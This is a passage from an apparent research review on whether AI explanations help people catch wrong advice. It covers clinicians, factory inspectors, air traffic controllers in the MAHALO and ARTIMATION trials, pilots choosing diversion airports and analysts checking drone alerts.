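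The participants may not have known to look for bias. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67 percent were unaware that a model could be systematically biased. The researchers also suggested that clinicians might need more training with the explanations, or that text might work better than images.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research with clinicians, describes a similar result from an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction. Accuracy did not rise significantly with the map, even though it always came last and so gave the neurosurgeons another look at the scan. The table compares these results with the others, in percent correct. For the beer reviews, "bare output" includes the AI's confidence.

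| Task | Alone | Bare output | Output with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82 | 89 | 88 |
| Respiratory failure, ordinary model | 73.0 | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | 73.0 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| Brain scans | 82.5 | 87.7 | 88.5 |

In every row, the prediction changed accuracy more than the explanation did. Comparing only the first and last columns would show gains of 4 to 6 points from explained AI in three of the tasks, but most of those gains came from the prediction.

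### Experiments in which explanations helped

Explanations benefit professionals most clearly in visual inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In one, workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. In the other, radiologists made 5,650 judgements about whether chest X-rays showed lung lesions. In both, some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the AI.

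The heatmap improved the factory workers' performance by 7.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and the radiologists' by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3). The experiments compared predictions with and without an explanation, so the gain can be attributed to the explanation. The performance measure averages accuracy on defective items and accuracy on sound ones, so participants could not score well by calling everything sound. Each person made many judgements, so the number of judgements overstates the size of the experiments.

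A heatmap suits this kind of work because a defect has a location. If the AI predicts a fault and the heatmap highlights one corner of a circuit board, the inspector can test the prediction by checking that corner instead of searching the whole board.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) studied this saving of effort directly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people decide, in effect, whether checking an AI is worth the effort. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people will either do the task themselves or accept the AI's answer, and the explanation will make little difference. If checking takes much less work, people have a reason to use the explanation.

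Their 731 participants, spread over five experiments, worked with a simulated AI to find the right exit from a maze. This task makes it easy to vary the effort needed to check the AI's answer. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but following a line already drawn through it takes seconds, and if the line crosses a wall, the answer is wrong. In a small maze, finding the exit takes a person barely longer than checking the line. As the researchers predicted, explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard but made little difference when it was easy. Explanations that were harder to follow reduced overreliance less, and the size of the payment for a right answer also affected overreliance.

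Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations did not make the answers easy enough to check. The beer reviews are consistent with this, since participants can read a short review in seconds and highlighting a few words saves them little time. Mazes are an unusually favourable case, though, because a valid path proves the answer, whereas a list of weather factors can only support a runway warning.

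### What the pooled results show

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, combined such experiments to calculate average effects. People given AI predictions with explanations performed better than people working without AI. Adding explanations to the predictions made no significant difference. The first comparison has the same problem as the anaesthetist study because it does not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

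*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments and 370 measured effects. It compares people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), though it did better than people alone by 0.64. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI and lose when the AI was better. Whether the system gave explanations made no significant difference to these results.

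The average result is more favourable for trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. Together, the three analyses suggest that explanations tend to raise trust more reliably than they improve decisions.

Explanations can help in some tasks and harm in others even when their average effect is near zero. If they add 8 points of accuracy in one task and subtract 4 in each of two others, the average is zero, but a designer would want to know which tasks they help. The averages also combine heatmaps, highlighted words and lists of factors, which support different kinds of checking. Most of the underlying experiments measured accuracy, but Bansal and colleagues found that accuracy can stay level while people accept more wrong advice.

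### How people read attributions

Whether explanations help people catch errors depends on how people use them. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 university students to think aloud as they guessed an AI's answers about wine quality and two other subjects. Each case had five factors. Some students saw only the factors' values, some also saw how important each factor was, and others saw attributions from SHAP or LIME, drawn as bars pointing towards one answer or the other.

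All the students who used attributions settled on adding up the bars. They usually looked only at the largest bars and considered the smaller ones when the total was close to zero. One student just counted how many bars pointed each way. Students who saw how important each factor was but not its direction used several methods, including a flawed one that ignored the factors' values. Some students found the explanations confusing and stopped using them.

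The students' task was to guess the AI's prediction, and adding up the bars is a sensible way to do that. It can't show whether the prediction is right, because summing SHAP's attributions only reproduces the AI's answer, which a reader may take as confirmation. To catch an error, the reader has to look beyond the bars and check whether the inputs are true and whether anything is missing. Rawshan and colleagues did not test whether people do this when their task is to judge the prediction.

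### Explanations or evidence

Language models can now write a fluent justification for almost any answer, and designers can also show the documents the answer is based on. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use justifications and source documents together in *Show me the evidence*. They gave 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two source documents that participants could open on the same screen. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or ask for more research.

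A control group saw only the AI's verdict and its score. Another group also read a justification of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

| | Justification of the verdict | Account of the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

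The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong, but they made people much less likely to open all the documents. Participants used the documents more than any other source of information, and some said that comparing an explanation with the documents had exposed mistakes in the AI's reasoning.

Warren and colleagues think that easy access to evidence may have prevented the overreliance that earlier studies of written explanations found. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without them. The drop in checking did no measurable harm here, but it could if the document left unopened were the one that contradicted the AI. Marusich and colleagues' participants, who followed more wrong predictions after reading written explanations, may have had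 less evidence to check them against.

### Disagreement about how to measure reliance

Whether people in an experiment relied too much on the AI can depend on how overreliance is defined. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo et al., 2026) lists three definitions in current use. Under one, people over-rely if they accept advice more often than it is right. Under another, they over-rely if they accept wrong advice more often than right advice. The strictest compares how often people accept wrong advice when their own first answer was right with how often they accept right advice when their first answer was wrong.

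The participants in *Show me the evidence* relied too much on the AI by one of these definitions, because they used 55 percent of its verdicts when only 50 percent were right. They did not rely too much by another definition, because they could partly tell right verdicts from wrong ones, using 73 percent of the right ones and 36 percent of the wrong ones. The strictest definition does not apply, because the researchers did not ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's verdict.

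Asking people for an unaided answer first, as the RAIR and RSR measures require, may change the result. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the formula caught more errors when they first made their own estimates. A test that always begins with an unaided answer could therefore make explanations look safer than they are in ordinary use. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used a multi-step procedure.

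Their review also found mixed results. Researchers reported that a design change made reliance more appropriate in seven of the experiments, made it less appropriate in five, and had no clear effect in six. These figures cover every kind of design change, including explanations, so they are not a success rate for explanations alone.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, argue that researchers should judge explanations by whether they serve their purpose. For decision support, they propose measuring how well the person and the AI perform together, and always including a group without explanations. They also repeated five earlier experiments with 14 language models in place of the participants, to see whether the models would rank the explanations as people had. Agreement was generally positive but uneven, and even a correct ranking would not show how often a tired inspector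 will accept a wrong explanation. Kenny and colleagues recommend the method as a supplement to tests with people.

### Explanations as a means of checking

Most of these results fit the idea that an explanation improves decisions when it lets a person check the output against information the model lacked or did not use properly. Without such a check, the explanation mainly makes the output more persuasive. Fok and Weld (2023) argue similarly in *In Search of Verifiability*, attributing the disappointing results to explanations that do not help people verify the AI's answer.

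The factory experiment fits well, because the heatmap showed inspectors where to look and they could then check that spot with their own eyes and experience. Highlighted words in a beer review don't help readers check the AI's answer in this way. Readers already have the whole review, and the highlights mostly draw attention to the words that favour that answer. That would explain why the highlights helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

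In the maze experiments, the whole maze was on the screen, so participants knew nothing about it that the AI did not. They could still test the AI's answer independently, with less work than finding it themselves. Special knowledge, such as an airport operator's knowledge that a crew has just swept the runway, is therefore only one way to test an output. A source document or a second instrument can also provide a test.

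The apartment experiments are harder to reconcile with the account. Participants who saw the formula could tell that the model added a very large amount to the price for a third bathroom, and most people know that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is strange. They had what they needed to check the explanation, but they still did worse than participants who didn't see the formula. Being able to check an explanation is evidently not enough if the explanation takes attention away from the case. The message about unusual apartments removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula but didn't turn it into an advantage.

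Heatmaps also had different effects in similar tasks. They helped radiologists find lung lesions, but similar explanations did little for clinicians diagnosing respiratory failure with a biased model. This may be because a lesion is in a particular place, while the clinicians had to choose between diseases that can affect the same parts of the lungs. A heatmap might then show them which areas the model relied on, but little about whether it had interpreted those areas correctly. This reason is speculative, and the neurosurgeons' results show that an image explanation may add little even for specialists.

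Two smaller results are also hard to explain by whether people could check the AI's advice. Explanations improved participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong about book reviews but not when it was wrong about beer reviews, although participants could check both in the same way. And when Schemmer and colleagues highlighted words in hotel reviews, people accepted more correct advice but did not accept significantly more wrong advice, even though nobody could verify from a few words whether a review was genuine.

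The experiments differ in their tasks, participants and explanations, and any of these might be why their results differ. A more direct test would give half of the participants a relevant fact that the model lacks, such as that a crew has swept the runway, and show explanations to half of each group. If the account is right, the explanations should mainly help the people who have the extra fact.

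## Simulator experiments with air traffic controllers, pilots and drone operators

Controllers and pilots have years of training, know what their colleagues would do and often have little time to read. Several research teams have therefore tested advice and explanations on them in simulators. Most of these experiments measured whether people liked and accepted the advice. Only two, one with pilots and one on drone alerts, deliberately included bad advice to see who would follow it.

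### The controller's task

En-route controllers manage aircraft at cruising altitude. Each is responsible for a block of airspace, called a sector, and must keep aircraft at the same altitude apart, usually by at least 5 nautical miles. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers that distance in 40 seconds, so controllers look ahead for conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft whose paths will bring them too close together. To resolve a conflict, the controller tells one or both pilots to turn, change altitude or change speed.

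Most conflicts have several safe solutions. A controller can turn either aircraft left or right, by a few degrees early on or by more later. Some controllers prefer a wide margin between the aircraft, while others accept a narrow one that uses less fuel and time.

A decision support system can propose one of these solutions as an advisory. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues used a simulator that displayed the advisory as a line on the radar screen showing a new heading for one aircraft. The controller could accept it, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead.

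Explaining an advisory is different from explaining a risk estimate. The controller can already see the aircraft's positions, speeds and altitudes, so a list of influential inputs would add little. The explanations in the controller trials mostly covered what the screen does not show, namely why the system recommends one turn over another and the predicted distance between the aircraft when they pass.

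### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The MUFASA project tested whether controllers prefer advice that matches their own style. Sixteen controllers solved conflicts by hand, and the researchers later replayed some of those solutions to them, disguised as advice from a machine. According to Westin and colleagues, the controllers accepted these replays more often than other advisories, agreed with them more and responded faster. However, they rejected their own earlier solutions 25 percent of the time.

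*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, examined three possible reasons: controllers might be biased against machines, they might solve the same conflict differently on different days, or the display might not have shown them enough about the advisory.

Nine trainee controllers tested two versions of the display, a diagram around the selected aircraft. The simpler version showed which headings other traffic blocked at the aircraft's current speed. The richer version used coloured triangles to show the blocked headings at every speed, which made it easier to see which aircraft was in the way. Trainees said the triangles helped them understand the reasons for an advisory, but they also found this version more cluttered.

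The trainees accepted 13 of 18 advisories with each display, so the richer one made no difference to acceptance. They accepted 14 of the 18 advisories that matched their own style and 12 of the 18 that followed a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 18 decisions per display, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. It was also a weak test of explanations, because the triangles described the traffic but did not explain why the system had chosen one solution over another.

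Five experienced controllers took part in a separate test of bias against machines. They accepted 19 of 20 advisories, whether the researchers attributed them to a controller or to automation. Two participants said they had accepted advisories they did not agree with. High acceptance is therefore poor evidence that controllers think the advice is good.

Controllers' inconsistency plausibly explains at least some of the rejections in MUFASA. In the follow-up, 14 controllers and trainees each solved one conflict four times without advice. Ten solved it the same way every time by at least one of four definitions of "the same way", such as always turning the chosen aircraft behind the other. The other four varied by every definition. A controller who rejects their own solution from a month earlier may now prefer a different one, and an explanation would not change that preference.

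### MAHALO: matching advice and explaining it

The European project MAHALO tested matching and explanation in the same experiment. Controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand, six repetitions of six traffic situations. Westin and colleagues used the results to prepare three kinds of advisory:

- **Personal** advisories imitated the controller's own solutions.
- **Group** advisories came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions.
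- **Optimised** advisories ignored the controllers' habits and aimed to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

The controllers returned four to six weeks later. An automated agent now did the routine work, such as handing over flights to the next sector, and the controllers responded to its advisories. The screen showed each advisory in one of three ways. The first was the line alone, with no explanation. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would bring the aircraft too close to other traffic. The third added both the diagram and a written explanation, which included the system's target distance between the two aircraft as they passed.

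Each controller saw all nine combinations of three kinds of advisory and three displays in each of two conflicts. The aircraft's paths met at 68 degrees in one conflict and 134 degrees in the other. Data from two of the 34 controllers were faulty, which left 18 in Italy, who averaged about 21 years of experience, and 14 in Sweden, who averaged about 17. The researchers analysed the two countries separately because the advisories and the controls differed.

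| | Italy, 68° | Italy, 134° | Sweden, 68° | Sweden, 134° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the kind of advisory on agreement | p = .003 | Not significant | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| Advisories with the highest agreement | Optimised | Varied with the display | Personal and optimised | Personal and group |
| Overall effect of the display on agreement | None | None | None | None |

The kind of advisory clearly affected how much controllers agreed with it. The display had no significant overall effect on agreement or any other measure, including workload and response time. Acceptance also varied significantly in three of the four columns, and most of the reported differences were between kinds of advisory. But the researchers tested acceptance across all nine combinations of advisory and display at once, and that test alone cannot separate their effects.

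Controllers did not always prefer advice modelled on themselves. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, they agreed more with the optimised advisories than with the personal ones, and even rated the optimised ones as closer to how they would have solved the conflict. The personal models were probably inaccurate. Each was based on only six solutions per conflict, and most controllers had not solved the conflict the same way every time. This was too little data to train the models, so the researchers built them by looking for patterns in each person's solutions.

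The optimised advisories also differed between the countries. In Italy they came early and proposed a turn of about 15 degrees, with a target separation of roughly 7 nautical miles. In Sweden they came later, with a target of more than 10 nautical miles. This difference in separation may explain why their popularity changed.

One result did involve the display, in the Italian 134-degree conflict. As the display gave more information, controllers agreed more with group advisories but less with personal and optimised ones (p = .011). This result came from one of 16 such tests, covering four measures in four sets of data. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 56 percent, so the result needs replication.

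### What the controllers did with the extra information

Westin and colleagues suggest that the explanation helped controllers see whether an advisory suited them. It showed the system's target distance between passing aircraft, which controllers could compare with the distance they preferred. A controller who prefers a gap of 7 miles may accept an advisory shown only as a line without knowing that it will produce a gap of 10. If the screen also shows the distance, the same controller may reduce the turn.

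To explore this idea, the researchers split each group of controllers in two by how close their usual gap was to the one in the optimised advisory. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, with the full explanation, the closer half typically left the planned gap unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, the closer half typically changed it by 1.05 nautical miles and the other half by 3.24.

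These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. Seven measures, three displays and four sets of data allow 84 comparisons between the two halves, and 11 of them reached the usual threshold for significance. Chance alone would produce about four. In one of the 11, contrary to the pattern, the half whose preferences were further from the advisory agreed with it more. The pattern is still plausible, and it would explain why the display had no overall effect, because the same information would make some controllers keener on the advice and others less keen.

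If so, acceptance is the wrong test of an explanation. Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help users decide whether a solution suits the situation, even if they do not accept it more often as a result. This resembles calibrated trust, except that the controllers were comparing the advice with their own preferences. Both a 7-mile and a 10-mile gap are safe, so the experiment does not show that explanations help controllers notice an unsafe advisory.

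The advisories also caused little confusion for the explanations to clear up. In the Swedish 68-degree conflict, at least three-quarters of the controllers rated their understanding of the personal and optimised advisories at 5 or 6 out of 6 when the screen showed only the line. Experienced controllers can usually see why a system would turn one of two converging aircraft. An explanation might help more when five aircraft are involved and the solution is hard to recognise.

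### Two reports of one ARTIMATION trial

ARTIMATION, another European project, developed explanations for two tasks. CORDIS's *Building trust in air traffic management AI* describes the tasks as resolving conflicts and understanding delays. The conflict trial involved 11 experts, mostly instructors at a French school for controllers, and 10 students about to start work. Two papers on the trial give conflicting accounts of whether the participants wanted the explanation.

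The system used a genetic algorithm, which creates many possible solutions, keeps mostly the best, combines and alters them, and repeats the process. It scored each solution by how long any conflict lasted, how far the aircraft had to fly and how many instructions the controller had to give. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, compared three ways of presenting the result:

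- The **bare solution** showed the new paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The **heat map** added green areas where an aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would come too close to another.
- The **storyboard** showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and the last safe moment to act.

The heat map shows the solutions that the algorithm tried. It is not a feature attribution, although SHAP and LIME explanations of images are often displayed as heat maps too. A controller can use it to check whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right, or how long an instruction can wait, so it is more useful for checking an advisory than a list of influential inputs would be.

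Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, looked at one of the three displays for between 30 and 60 seconds, drew the solution they wanted and answered questions. The 2024 paper by Hurter and colleagues reports average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Bare solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use the tool would be easy | 4.11 | 3.56 | 2.78 |
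| The tool is clear and understandable | 3.67 | 3.22 | 2.56 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| I would like to use the tool in future | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |
| I like the interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |
| The tool would make me more accurate | 3.44 | 3.22 | 3.11 |

These averages probably do not cover all 21 participants. The paper's two tables of scores contain 45 averages, and all but two are whole numbers divided by nine, rounded to two decimal places (4.11, for example, is 37 divided by 9), as they would be if nine people had answered rather than 21. The paper does not identify the group, but the scores match its account of the experts, who were neutral about using the bare solution in future and did not want the other two displays.

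Participants in the full sample also found the bare solution more acceptable than the heat map (p = .033) and the storyboard (p < .001). Much of this difference came from the experts, since the students' ratings did not differ significantly between displays. Trust did not differ significantly between displays in the full sample, though students trusted the advisories more than experts did.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) analyses the bare solution and the heat map again, without the storyboard. The participants appear to be the same people, since the school, task, group sizes, ages and sexes match. The paper averages the same two statements, about liking the interface and wanting to use the tool, and calls the result willingness to use. It reports a significant effect of the heat map (p = .048) and concludes that the explanation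 made people more willing to use the system.

If the two papers do cover the same people and answers, they cannot both be right about which of the two averages is higher. The test in the later paper shows only that the averages differ, and the text does not give them. The interviews support the earlier paper. All 11 experts and six of the ten students preferred the bare solution, while three students chose the heat map and one the storyboard. Cartocci and colleagues also report that the experts favoured the bare solution. The claim that the heat map made controllers more willing to use the system is therefore doubtful.

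The papers are easier to reconcile on how much participants thought the tool would improve their work. Cartocci and colleagues found no significant effect of the heat map (p = .620), and the earlier paper also reports no significant difference between displays.

The later paper also measures mental workload from the brain's electrical activity, dividing the strength of one rhythm at the front of the head by the strength of another further back. This ratio tends to rise with mental effort. The display had a significant effect on the ratio (p = .034), and Cartocci and colleagues report that the heat map lowered it. The effect was small, accounting for about 2 percent of the variation.

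In the interviews, however, participants said that the heat map took longer to analyse and could hide important information on the radar. Reading it might take less effort at any one moment but more time overall. Lower measured effort could also mean either that checking was easier or that participants checked less, and these have opposite implications for safety.

The solutions that participants drew after every display could have helped to settle this. The researchers could have measured how often these solutions were safe, how efficient they were and how often they copied the advisory. Neither paper reports such results, and Cartocci and colleagues name the lack of data on speed, accuracy and errors as a limitation. In the interviews, some participants, mostly students, said that they had begun to doubt their own solution when the system proposed a different one. Without results on the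 solutions, the trial cannot show whether an explanation made that doubt more or less justified.

### Explaining take-off delays to controllers

ARTIMATION's other trial more closely resembles the Oslo runway display. In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Jmoona, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) used SHAP, LIME and DALEX to explain predictions of how late a flight would take off. They measured how closely the explanations imitated the model and asked controllers to evaluate them.

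The explanations imitated the model successfully, but controllers preferred an explanation designed around their needs and found it more usable. An explanation can imitate a model successfully and still list factors that a controller has no use for. Controllers also have more time to read an explanation of a predicted delay than during a conflict. But their preference does not show that either explanation would help them recognise a bad forecast.

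### What controllers' advisers recommend

Members of both project teams drew joint lessons from MAHALO and the ARTIMATION conflict trial in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023). They recommend explanations mainly for work without time pressure, such as planning and training. They also recommend giving reasons when the system and the controller disagree. In their view, the most beneficial advice closely matched the controller's style and included little explanation.

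The advice about time pressure is based on opinion, because neither trial compared a rushed task with an unhurried one, though it is sensible and agrees with what the ARTIMATION participants said. The claim about the greatest benefit goes further than the MAHALO results, in which personal advisories did not always do best and the amount of explanation had no overall effect. A system could also match a controller's style so well that it repeats the controller's mistakes. Cocchioni and colleagues recognise a version of this problem and recommend checking the performance of personalised systems separately.

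### Pilots choosing where to land

When a flight can't reach its destination, the pilots have to choose another airport. They weigh the distance, fuel, weather, runway and help available on the ground, sometimes within minutes. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, gave this task to 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator, with a tablet that listed nearby airports. Each pilot used one of four versions of the software, so there were eight pilots per version:

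- The **basic table** listed the facts about each airport without any AI support.
- The **recommendations** version put up to three airports at the top once an emergency began and coloured any facts that counted against an airport yellow or red.
- **Continuous support** gave no recommendations. It coloured possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, so that pilots could plan before anything went wrong.
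- The **combined** version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The researchers wanted to know whether recommendations change the order in which pilots think. A pilot reasoning forward starts from the situation, works out some options and then chooses, while one reasoning backward starts from the recommended airport and looks for something wrong with it. Backward reasoning is dangerous because the pilot may consider only the factors the system displays.

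The third scenario tested this. A power cut had closed Hamburg airport, and the software recommended nearby Hanover, which looked like a good choice. But the software did not consider traffic, and many other aircraft bound for Hamburg would also be heading to Hanover. The researchers had told the pilots that the software considered only what was in the table. They counted any pilot who chose Hanover without thinking about traffic as over-relying on the software.

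| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Basic table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the basic table was statistically significant (p = .02 in a one-sided test). Overreliance was six times as likely with recommendations in this sample, but the true size of the effect is very uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 0.92 to 39). The differences among the three AI versions could easily be due to chance. For example, six pilots overrelied on the AI with recommendations and four with continuous support (p = .30 in the same test).

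The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of explanations, because every version that made recommendations also coloured the problems. But it does show that professional pilots with reasons on the screen and a warning about the software's limits still overlooked a factor the software had left out. The two pilots in the recommendations group who thought of the traffic had both first set the recommendations aside and come up with their own options.

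The colouring also gave one accurate but minor fact too much weight. Berlin was a good alternative, and seven of the eight pilots with the basic table chose it. Its runway was slightly wet, which those pilots dismissed as unimportant or did not mention. The AI versions marked this in red, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the wet runway harmless. A feature attribution could have the same effect by placing a true but unimportant factor at the top of a list.

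The other two scenarios showed less about overreliance. After an engine failure, 30 of the 32 pilots chose the recommended airport, Paris Charles de Gaulle, as the researchers had intended. In a medical emergency over the Atlantic, the researchers expected pilots to resist the recommendation of Casablanca, because four other pilots had resisted it in earlier discussions of the scenario. But 31 of the 32 chose it, including seven of the eight without AI.

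Support sometimes saved time in these scenarios. After the engine failure, pilots decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner with the AI versions than with the basic table. In the medical emergency, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although this difference was not significant at the usual level (p = .073). Pilots with recommendations alone were no faster than those with continuous support in any scenario. Zhang and colleagues suggest that checking the recommendation used up the time it had saved. With continuous support beforehand, pilots could use a recommendation to confirm a plan they had already made.

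In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said that the main benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the basic table provided. Their questions were mostly practical. Only three asked why the system had made a recommendation, while 17 asked what it had taken into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Answering that question would take a clear definition of each column rather than an explanation of the ranking.

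### Asking an AI about drone alerts

The drone experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, which illustrated the RAIR and RSR measures earlier, tested whether a written answer to a question is easier to use than a dashboard full of charts. Its 57 participants had to have experience with AI, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report that any of them operated drones. The participants checked alerts after the event, not while flying a drone or stopping an attack.

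One group saw only the system's verdicts. A second had a dashboard with SHAP attributions, charts of how each factor generally affects the model's output, counterfactual explanations and a tool for trying different inputs. A third could question a language model that used the same methods and summarised the results in words. The researchers chose alerts on which the system's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right, so participants could not simply trust the confident verdicts.

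| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Switched to the right answer when first wrong (RAIR) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Kept the right answer when the system was wrong (RSR) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Participants who used the conversational version kept their answer only 11 percent of the time when they were right at first and the system was wrong. They agreed with the system slightly more often than the dashboard group but were slightly less accurate. The system was correct on 14 of the 20 alerts, so a person who accepted every verdict would have had an accuracy of 0.70. The conversational group's accuracy was 0.71, so they gained almost nothing by investigating.

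Participants rated the conversational version's explanations as somewhat more useful than the dashboard's (4.10 against 3.90) and rated their trust in the two almost equally (4.23 against 4.20), so a questionnaire alone would have favoured the conversational version. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the advice easier to accept and the underlying evidence easier to skip. This is reasonable, but the experiment did not record whether participants inspected less evidence.

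The size of the difference between the dashboard and the conversation is uncertain. The published tests compare all three groups at once, with no separate test of these two. Each participant's score also depends on only a handful of alerts, because each saw six wrong verdicts and not all of those count towards RSR. Scores varied widely within each group. The drop from 0.57 with bare verdicts to 0.11 with conversation is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with conversation needs another experiment.

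The study used a version of Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024. A newer model might summarise the evidence more accurately or point out weaknesses in the verdict. It might also be more persuasive when the verdict is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues recommend making users check a claim against the data before they can confirm it, but they did not test this.

### Rare errors, busy sectors and long use

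The trials with controllers don't answer the most important safety question, whether explanations help controllers catch unsafe advice, because none of them reports a test with advice known to be unsafe. In MAHALO, 32 controllers responded to 18 advisories each, a total of 576. If a system gave unsafe advice once in 1,000 cases, researchers would expect less than one unsafe advisory in an experiment of that size. To test whether explanations help, they would have to insert errors deliberately, as the pilot and drone studies did.

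The samples are also too small to rule out moderate benefits. With 18 controllers who each use two displays, a standard test needs a difference of at least about 0.7 standard deviations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 14 controllers, the difference must be about 0.8. MAHALO found no overall effect, which suggests that the explanations had no large, consistent effect on the measures, but they could have had smaller ones. Trained controllers are hard to recruit, so researchers may have to pool results from several centres that use the same displays and scenarios.

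Time pressure was lower than in a busy sector. In MAHALO, the automated agent handled the routine work and each run contained a single conflict. In the ARTIMATION conflict trial, participants studied the explanation after the traffic video had ended, so reading it could not make them miss another aircraft. The pilots worked alone, but airliners normally have two pilots, and a second might have remembered the traffic at Hanover. In real work, reading explanations could therefore interfere more with other tasks than it did in these trials, or the explanations could be less necessary.

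A session of two or three hours also cannot show what happens after months of mostly correct advice. The experts in the ARTIMATION trial had years of experience with ordinary radar displays but little practice with the heat map, so some of their dislike might fade. They might also pay less attention to the explanations over time. Several controllers told Hurter and colleagues that once they trusted such a tool, they might carry out its suggestions without checking them, and that their skills could decline.

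## What operators say they need, and an alert they follow without reasons

In most of the simulator trials, researchers designed the explanations and then asked air traffic control officers (ATCOs) about them. For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) instead began by asking controllers what they would use an explanation for. They thought the answers might explain why controllers in trials such as ARTIMATION had preferred displays without explanations.

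They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, who had 7.8 years of experience on average. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system detects a conflict and proposes turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. They then considered eleven purposes an explanation might serve. The table gives the results for nine.

| Purpose | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
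|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 of 8 |
| Telling a supervisor why the action was the safest | 7 of 8 |
| Finding out why two similar conflicts got different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Learning from the system | 6 of 8 |
| Resolving a disagreement with the system | 4 of 8 |
| Modifying the advice | 4 of 8 |
| Balancing several objectives | 4 of 8 |
| Deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 1 of 8, and 2 more on request |
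| Following advice they already agree with | 0 of 8, and 1 on request |

The other two purposes were checking that the advice was safe and finding out why the system had put one aircraft ahead of an equally urgent one. Controllers strongly wanted reasons for both.

### Reasons for the report

Controllers most wanted explanations when they had to account for a decision to someone else. But when they ranked the purposes of explanations by importance, safety came first, with a median rank of 1.5, and reports and supervisors came last, with 9.25 and 9.5. With only eight people, the differences between rankings were not statistically significant. One controller said reports and briefings were more suited to managers. Several hoped mainly that AI would save them paperwork, for example by transcribing radio calls or replaying the traffic.

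Reasons may therefore be more useful for accountability after the event than for decisions in the moment. Two controllers wanted reasons mainly after live operations, for learning or for comparing conflicts. One said they would rarely need an explanation for advice they had rejected, though another thought an explanation could completely change their decision.

The interviews probably overstate the demand for reasons in reports. The researchers described reporting as documenting an action "and its rationale", so a controller could hardly do it without giving reasons. The question about supervisors also presupposed a need for an explanation.

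A report also has to give the controller's own reasons for acting, which a local explanation of the system's advice does not include. Two controllers liked the idea of AI writing a report in a way that protected them. An investigator would learn more from a record of what the screen showed at the time than from a justification written later.

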